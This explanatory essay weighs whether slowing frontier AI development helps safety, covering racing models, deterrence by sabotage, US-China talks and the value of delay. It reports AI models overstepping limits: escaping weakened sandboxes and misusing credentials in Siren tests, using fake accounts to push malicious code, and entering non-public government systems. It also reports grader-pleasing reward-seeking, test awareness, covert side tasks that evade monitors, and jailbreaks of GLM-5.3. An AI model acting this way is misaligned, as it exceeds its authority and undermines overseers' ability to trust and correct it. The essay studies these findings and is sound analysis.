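Restricting a model can give defenders only a few months before a competitor releases one with similar abilities. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and restricted it to trusted defenders, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and found that, like Mythos, it could build complete attacks by itself (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

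Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to find more flaws and also shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

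By late October, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures had become known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the risks began to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Nobody has shown how many of that month's problems were due to open models.

Whether slowing frontier development would give defenders more time depends on who slows down. Suppose open developers are six months behind the closed companies at today's pace. If everyone worked at half speed, the gap would grow to twelve months, and defenders would have twice as long to prepare for each new capability. If only the closed companies halved their speed, the open developers would catch up in a year. Attackers would get a given capability no earlier than before, but defenders would have lost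 their head start. In practice, open developers learn from the closed companies and would probably slow down somewhat too.

Slowing frontier AI development could delay future capabilities, but it could not recall those already released in GLM-5.3. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the warning to mean that governments no longer think they can keep such capabilities from malicious users.

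If open models also trail by six to seven months in cryptography, one could rediscover the weaknesses around mid-2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching. The date could be earlier or later, because the companies have not disclosed when they found the weaknesses, and they used models stronger than those on sale. Organisations that need several years to switch would not finish in time either way.

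A company can also give defenders more time without slowing its research, by giving them access to a model earlier or releasing it to the public later. Anthropic did this with Mythos, but maintainers still didn't have enough time to work through the flaws the model found.

### Biological misuse

Biology has no comparable record of flaws found and fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Downloadable models can be released without such safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and it refused none of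 the dual-use tasks it received, which have both peaceful and harmful applications.

A novice who gets answers from a model may still fail for lack of laboratory skill or materials. But defence is much slower in biology than in software, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. A six-month window would therefore be less useful in biology than in software, and a delay that lengthened it would be more useful.

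### Resilience instead of delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* for focusing on defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want protections that still work when dangerous users have good models. They call societal resilience the most neglected of these protections and want it to become central. In security, that could mean paying more people to check and repair software and getting updates to users faster. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

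Their argument fits the security evidence well in one respect, because repairs are in short supply and a pause in AI development would not produce any by itself. But they also hold that people and organisations change slowly, a view that goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If institutions adapt slowly, resilience will also arrive slowly, which strengthens the case for delay.

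The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence, also objects that some technologies favour attack. In those cases, giving both sides better tools leaves defenders behind however hard they work. Software is a mixed case. An attacker needs only one open flaw and a defender has to close them all, but the defender can scan a program before releasing it, and a good repair lasts. Cryptography favours the defender as long as the new mathematics holds, while biology probably favours the attacker.

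MIRI's objection is strongest when the attacker is a misaligned superintelligence, which could find new weaknesses faster than people repaired the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle, and they doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended research that might produce it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Those results are evidence about how soon such an attacker might exist, but not about whether any amount of resilience would be enough to withstand it.

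## The race between companies and countries

Some of the people hurrying to build superintelligence have described it as a mortal danger. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and note that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

They can believe this and still hurry. A developer who expects rivals to build the technology anyway gains little safety by stopping and loses any say in how the first system is made. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. This belief is convenient for a company that also wants to profit from the technology, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is driving it. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them stopped,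 but none gains by stopping alone.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by taking fewer precautions. The model uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random, and every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
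- μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by taking more risk.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

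Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both have chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth *se* × ε/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

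**s = μ / 2e**

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance of success, with no risk of disaster. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to be careful, but either could gain more by breaking it while the other kept it.

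Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the stronger team always wins, and it takes only the precautions that its lead allows: *s* equals the lead divided by *e*. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

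| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

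In the model, risk is lowest when teams don't know how close they or their rivals are to building AI, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers today can compare their released models on public tests within days, so they are probably closer to the case in which teams can see each other's progress, although they still keep their unreleased models secret.

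The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster and that one with full precautions never does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that capabilities are known exactly. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one commenter argues that teams will need some kinds of safety just to make their AI work in the real world, and proposes adding a government regulator. Accounting for either could lower the risk. But the teams in the model also know exactly how much danger they are creating, and a real team that underestimated it would take even fewer precautions.

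The model also leaves out time. Teams in the model can't wait, learn and try again, so it can't show whether an extra year would make AI safer. It does explain why developers left to themselves could choose less safety than all of them want, and why an agreement might help. Its result about information applies only to information about capability. Inspections showing that each side was keeping its promises would provide a different kind of information, which could make an agreement easier to keep.

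### Sabotage and preventive attack

Governments race for some of the same reasons as companies, but they can also attack each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state could use advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. It might develop a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. If it also had a system that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, it would have what the paper calls a strategic monopoly and could impose its will on everyone else.

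A state that built a superintelligence would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A rival might therefore attack before the project was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these precedents show that states can decide against preventive attacks even when leaders and thinkers take them seriously.

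Fear of losing could also make governments accept more risk from their own AI. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the racing model, a government that would rather risk extinction than let its rival win has an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out.

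Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. It could go further by openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection because hackers and insiders could still get in. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

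MAIM would itself be a form of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues say the stalemate may postpone superintelligence. They consider it more realistic than a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a good objection to an agreement based on trust, but a weaker one to a treaty with inspection and enforcement, which Scher and colleagues propose.

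*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but finds a permanent halt to progress implausible. It also warns that threats of sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. This is a problem for people who want companies to improve their security. Christiano's proposed pause would last until companies could prevent theft, but the same defences would remove the milder forms of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

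Deterrence also requires each side to notice a dangerous project in time and to distinguish it from an ordinary commercial one. A better training algorithm is harder to detect than a nuclear test because satellites cannot photograph it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreed rules on escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. With these measures, MAIM would closely resemble a verified treaty, except that states would have accepted inspection under threat.

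The danger of war is therefore a reason for a joint delay. If neither side is close to a decisive advantage, neither has much reason to strike first. A one-sided delay could increase the danger, because the state that stopped might turn to sabotage to keep its rival from gaining that advantage.

### How long the leader could stop

The strongest objection to delay is that rivals would overtake whoever stopped. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, rivals in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

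Newer figures for the first case are shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long downloadable models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American downloadable model, was 177 days behind. The figure for Kimi is close to Epoch AI's four-month average.

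A lag measured on one day can be misleading, because it changes whenever anyone releases a model. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points at its launch in October. Three of the leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had 53 each. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, with 58.

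The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail by roughly four to six months when the test data is public and eight to ten months when it is private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. If so, three months underestimates the gap in general ability. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, such as the ones that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. The true American lead is probably longer than three months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

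A rival that catches up with today's best model would still have to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take. If it takes ten years, a country that pauses for six months may lose its lead but has plenty of time to resume before anyone finishes. If it takes one year, the same pause could decide who builds it first. The objection that a pause would let a rival win is therefore strongest if superintelligence is close, which is also when more time is most needed.

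In the earlier formula, leakage should stay low while the pause is shorter than the lead and rise after that. A three-month American pause might cause little leakage, but a three-year pause would need China to take part. A single company could pause for even less time before leakage rose, because three American developers were within five points of each other in the October scores. It would first have to persuade its American competitors to pause too, and antitrust law may limit what they can agree to.

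The objection also assumes that it would be worse for the rival to win. GLM-5.2's weak safeguards against biological misuse are some evidence for this. But a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous whichever country built it, and nobody has shown that Chinese developers are worse at alignment. People who fear Chinese political dominance would still have a reason to worry about being overtaken even if the two countries' systems were equally safe.

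### Followers who learn from the leader

The follower might also slow down when the leader does, partly because it may rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

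Sources disagree about how much training on US models has helped Chinese developers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has an interest in attributing Chinese success to copying, and the other two may have an interest in playing it down.

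How far a follower would get ahead during a pause depends on how much of its speed comes from copying the leader. Suppose the follower is six months behind and the leader stops for a year. The follower can still learn from the leader's existing models, so it keeps its present pace and draws level after six months. It ends the year six months ahead if it can keep that pace without help, but only three months ahead if half its speed came from copying. Under the same assumptions, a three-year pause would put it 30 months ahead in the first case and 15 in the second.

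So distillation only weakens the objection. The leader would give up less by pausing briefly, but a follower that can make any progress by itself will eventually overtake a leader that has stopped completely. A leader that merely slowed down would be in a better position, and might never lose first place if it could still match the follower's unaided speed.

### Chips and export controls

The United States has a larger lead in computing power than in released models. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

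This compares one site with another, so it doesn't measure either country's total. Still, a shortage of chips could matter more in future than it does now. A company that automated its research would need chips to run its AI researchers and carry out their experiments. A rival with fewer chips might then match the leader's latest public model within months but still fail to keep up with the leader's recursive self-improvement. If better algorithms soon allowed the same progress with far fewer chips, the advantage of having more of them would shrink.

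The American government tries to preserve its lead by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. If these export controls work, they lengthen the lead and give the United States more time in which it could pause alone. But they also antagonise China, whose cooperation a longer pause would need. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its restrictions just before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved after their talks. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the new curbs could test the improvement in relations.

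Washington could offer to relax its chip export controls in exchange for limits on Chinese AI development. The offer would give China a real incentive to agree, but it would also be risky. If the agreement later collapsed, China would have more chips and the United States would have a shorter lead.

### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, though they have not agreed to slow AI development. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese statement refers only to "AI". ABC News' *China and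 the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

An incident channel could keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington was behind it.

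The same article says that neither government has stated publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, each side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it, and in July OpenAI itself took days to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

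China says it favours cooperation on AI safety. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so the report is good evidence of what Beijing wants to say publicly but weaker evidence of what it would accept. Coordinating on security risks is also a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop training more capable models.

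The American position is less settled. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Yet BigGo Finance reports that he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

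Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information, though distrust between the governments could hinder progress. These exchanges might reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and they would give each government some practice in judging whether the other keeps its word before either has to rely on it for something as demanding as a pause. They would not lengthen anyone's lead or commit anyone to wait.

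## What extra time buys for safety

A delay that every developer kept would still achieve little if nobody could turn the time into safety. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things that developing advanced AI safely depends on:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
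- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Safety progress lowers launch risk. Restraint provides the time for it, and without risk evaluation nobody knows when to stop waiting.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, argues for having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". Safety work takes time, and in some realistic scenarios developers will not have enough unless they slow down, so a society without that option could not deal with those scenarios. Someone who expects never to need the brakes can still accept this argument.

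Carlsmith prefers a series of checkpoints to a single long pause that solves the problem permanently. There would be a standard to meet before each new level of capability and a working procedure for approving the next step. He also thinks restraint could do harm, mainly by concentrating power over AI or by giving ground to authoritarian governments.

The amount of safety that extra time buys also affects whether a delay would hold. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if you expect it to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each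 side gains by rushing whatever the other does.

Suppose a country values its own victory at 1, survival after both countries wait at 0.6, and extinction at 0. If its rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it waits. If waiting cut the risk only to 20%, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the country would rush. Carlsmith's 10% is an assumption, so we can't use the example to estimate how much a real delay would help.

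### The sandbox record

Anthropic's tests provide an unusually detailed record of one kind of misbehaviour falling over time. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in which the company placed models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The fall took five months, from the publication of Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 to that of its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026.

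A separate test called Siren had a similar result. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives an agent a routine task and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help finish it, such as a password, a file or a simulated internet service. The test has 26 flawed environments and more than 1,700 scenarios. Nobody tells the agent that it may leave the sandbox, and some instructions add pressure, such as a deadline.

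*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Anthropic distinguishes reaching outside from using what is there, and counts use as misaligned only if the agent had no reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 misused outside material in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1, from September, did so in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. These newer models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so they had learned to avoid misusing outside material more than to avoid reaching outside.

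Extra time, Anthropic's work on the problem or its more capable models could explain the improvement between June and November, but the evidence best supports the work. In August, Anthropic blamed the incidents in its cybersecurity tests partly on "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and it announced changes it had made over the previous month. According to 杨, Anthropic's researchers think that new training data and practice at respecting boundaries during reinforcement learning may have helped, but they have not fully established the cause.

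Greater capability is a less convincing explanation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Despite this difference in skill, the two models used outside material at almost the same rate. A change in training that both received fits that result better, though two models are a small sample.

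Time alone explains very little, because some of the remedies were quick. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules in the model's instructions made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic also tried giving agents a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and checking their actions automatically before they ran. With all three measures, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Writing the six rules didn't require years of research, but someone had to notice that they were needed, and the problem became obvious only after real incidents.

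Anthropic also made these improvements in new models, so a pause that stopped all training might have prevented them along with the next gain in capability. Carlsmith therefore wants any restraint to allow alignment research on real AI systems.

Anthropic did not rate its models as safer overall when one kind of misbehaviour became less common. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, and an outside review, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees. The risk estimate can rise even as sandbox results improve, because it also has to cover faults that nobody has found, and the sandbox tests measure only a known one.

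Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Because suspicion does not always change what a model does, Anthropic counts a transcript only if evidence from inside the model connects its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate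 of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

In the published figures, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score, 36% and 35%, but Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in Siren at least seven times as often. So awareness as Anthropic measures it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. This comparison is weaker than a direct test because the awareness scores come from a different set of scenarios, and a model might find Siren easier to recognise.

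In a cybersecurity test with live internet access, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this is because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. While that disagreement is unresolved, the falling rates are uncertain evidence about the risk of launching them.

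### Training for the grader

Reinforcement learning could produce a model that does well on tests without having good aims. If the automated grader rewards honesty, a model that pursues honesty and one that pursues a high score will both behave honestly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart.

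Researchers made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. When the leadership prefers honesty, a model that follows its developers should break the promise less often, and one that follows the grader should break it more often.

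| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions tended to favour the grader, the later one far more. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also became more likely to adopt the programming style it believed the grader liked, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. The researchers used documents to give the models these beliefs because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in one example.

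These versions of o3 were trained for capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages do not describe a product that anyone uses. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training may not remove the tendency. When developers penalise a bad action, a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders dislike that action in that setting. It would then do well on alignment tests but still behave unpredictably when no grader was watching or the grader had lost its power.

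If developers spent a one-year delay training models to pass alignment tests, the scores could improve a great deal while the risk of launching them barely changed. To reduce that risk, developers would have to spend part of the year on better tests.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* about how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate them after an incident, and how all three may become harder. If oversight does get harder as models improve, researchers have a better chance of understanding current models than later ones. A pause in capabilities development would give them more time to do so, which is also an argument for pausing sooner.

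### Putting numbers on a year of waiting

Carlsmith works out how much safety progress would justify a delay. He first assumes an ideal delay, which everyone observes and which ends at the right moment. Even this delay has drawbacks, because in the meantime people die of other causes and civilisation faces other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. For threats to civilisation as a whole, he uses a risk of 0.1% a year, which adds up to roughly 10% over a century.

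Carlsmith concludes that even if a safe superintelligence would end all these dangers at once, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is "quite easy to achieve" for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

His reasoning fits in one line. If *m* is the yearly background risk, *P* is launch risk now and *P′* is launch risk a year from now, another year of waiting is worthwhile when

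**(1 − m)(1 − P′) > 1 − P**

The right-hand side is the chance of a good outcome from launching now. The left-hand side is the chance of surviving the year and then launching successfully. Starting from an illustrative launch risk of 10%, and with no leakage, the best length of delay is:

| Launch risk falls each year by | Counting the deaths of people alive now (m = 0.75%) | Counting threats to civilisation (m = 0.1%) |
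|---|---|---|
| A fifth of its current level | 5 years | 14 years |
| A twentieth of its current level | No delay | 32 years |

The answers range from no delay to 32 years, and they differ because of two inputs. The first is a moral judgement about how much weight to give future generations, and Carlsmith gives them a lot. The second is the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Nick Bostrom's model of the downsides of waiting also has to assume its rates. The sandbox results can't be used to estimate the rate, because a 92% fall in one kind of misbehaviour doesn't imply an equal fall in the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe.

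Slower progress can make the best delay longer, as in the right-hand column, because launch risk stays high enough for each small improvement to be worth waiting for. But once progress stops, there is no reason to wait. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would hold out for something like a formal proof of safety no matter how little each further year added.

Ryan Greenblatt approaches the question through plans that differ in how much time they provide. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks them by political will:

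- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in capability.
- Plan B has the US government secure a lead of one to three years.
- Plan C has a leading company spend its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment.
- Plan D has almost no institutional support, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

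Plan E involves even less political will. Any estimate of takeover risk under these plans is a judgement and cannot isolate the effect of time. A world that carried out Plan A would have ten years, but also governments that took the danger seriously, and probably better security and more money for safety. If its risk were much lower than Plan D's, the extra years might explain only part of the difference. The forecasting panel's comparison of slow and rapid AI progress has the same problem.

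It is also not obvious how a company would use even the few months of Plan C. A roadmap for such a company exists, but its writers call it "a very rough draft", according to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*.

### Handing the safety work to AI

A few months' delay would allow much more safety research if AI did the work. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and thinks restraint should mainly make time for automated alignment research. If AI made safety research ten times faster, a six-month pause could yield as much research as five years at today's pace. The gain would be smaller wherever the research had to wait for experiments or for people to check the results.

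This affects when to pause. Stopping now gives time mostly to people and to today's models. Stopping later, when AI can do most of the research, would fit more work into each month, but developers would be relying on more capable and possibly less trustworthy systems. They might also miss the chance to pause if a year or less separates automated research from superintelligence. Carlsmith mentions another reason to pause early, which is that the help AI gives to biological attackers may grow faster than defences improve before a later pause.

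Under a 2025 plan from Anthropic, researchers audit a model with many methods at once during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. A delay would allow more rounds of this process. If the same failure kept returning, they would change plans or try to explain why alignment looked intractable, which would be useful to know before building anything stronger. The plan depends on audits that can detect the problem, and a model that had learned to please its grader might pass them.

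MIRI's researchers are much less hopeful about alignment. An automated researcher that exploited loopholes in its tasks, as today's models do, could do the same in alignment research. Højmark and colleagues note that when the grader is flawed, a reward-seeking model pursues what looks correct over what is correct. Tests often expose the difference in programming, but no such test exists for a claim that some method will control a future superintelligence, because the superintelligence does not exist yet. Developers would therefore need to trust the automated researcher before they had worked out how to make AI trustworthy.

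According to Carlsmith, someone who expects alignment research on current kinds of AI to fail, or to accidentally produce capability breakthroughs, might not want that research done during a pause. They might prefer to give up on advanced AI, or to spend the time on technologies that enhance human intelligence so that more capable people could take over the problem. The treaty Scher and colleagues drafted is consistent with this view, since Carlsmith describes it as aimed purely at halting progress.

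He answers that a halt lasting several decades would be hard to sustain. Many actors could build AI unsafely, governments change, and research on algorithms is difficult to police. Enhanced humans might also have to study real AI systems eventually, and the same difficulties would return. So he thinks trying seriously to make automated alignment researchers safe is worthwhile, even for people who expect alignment to be hard.

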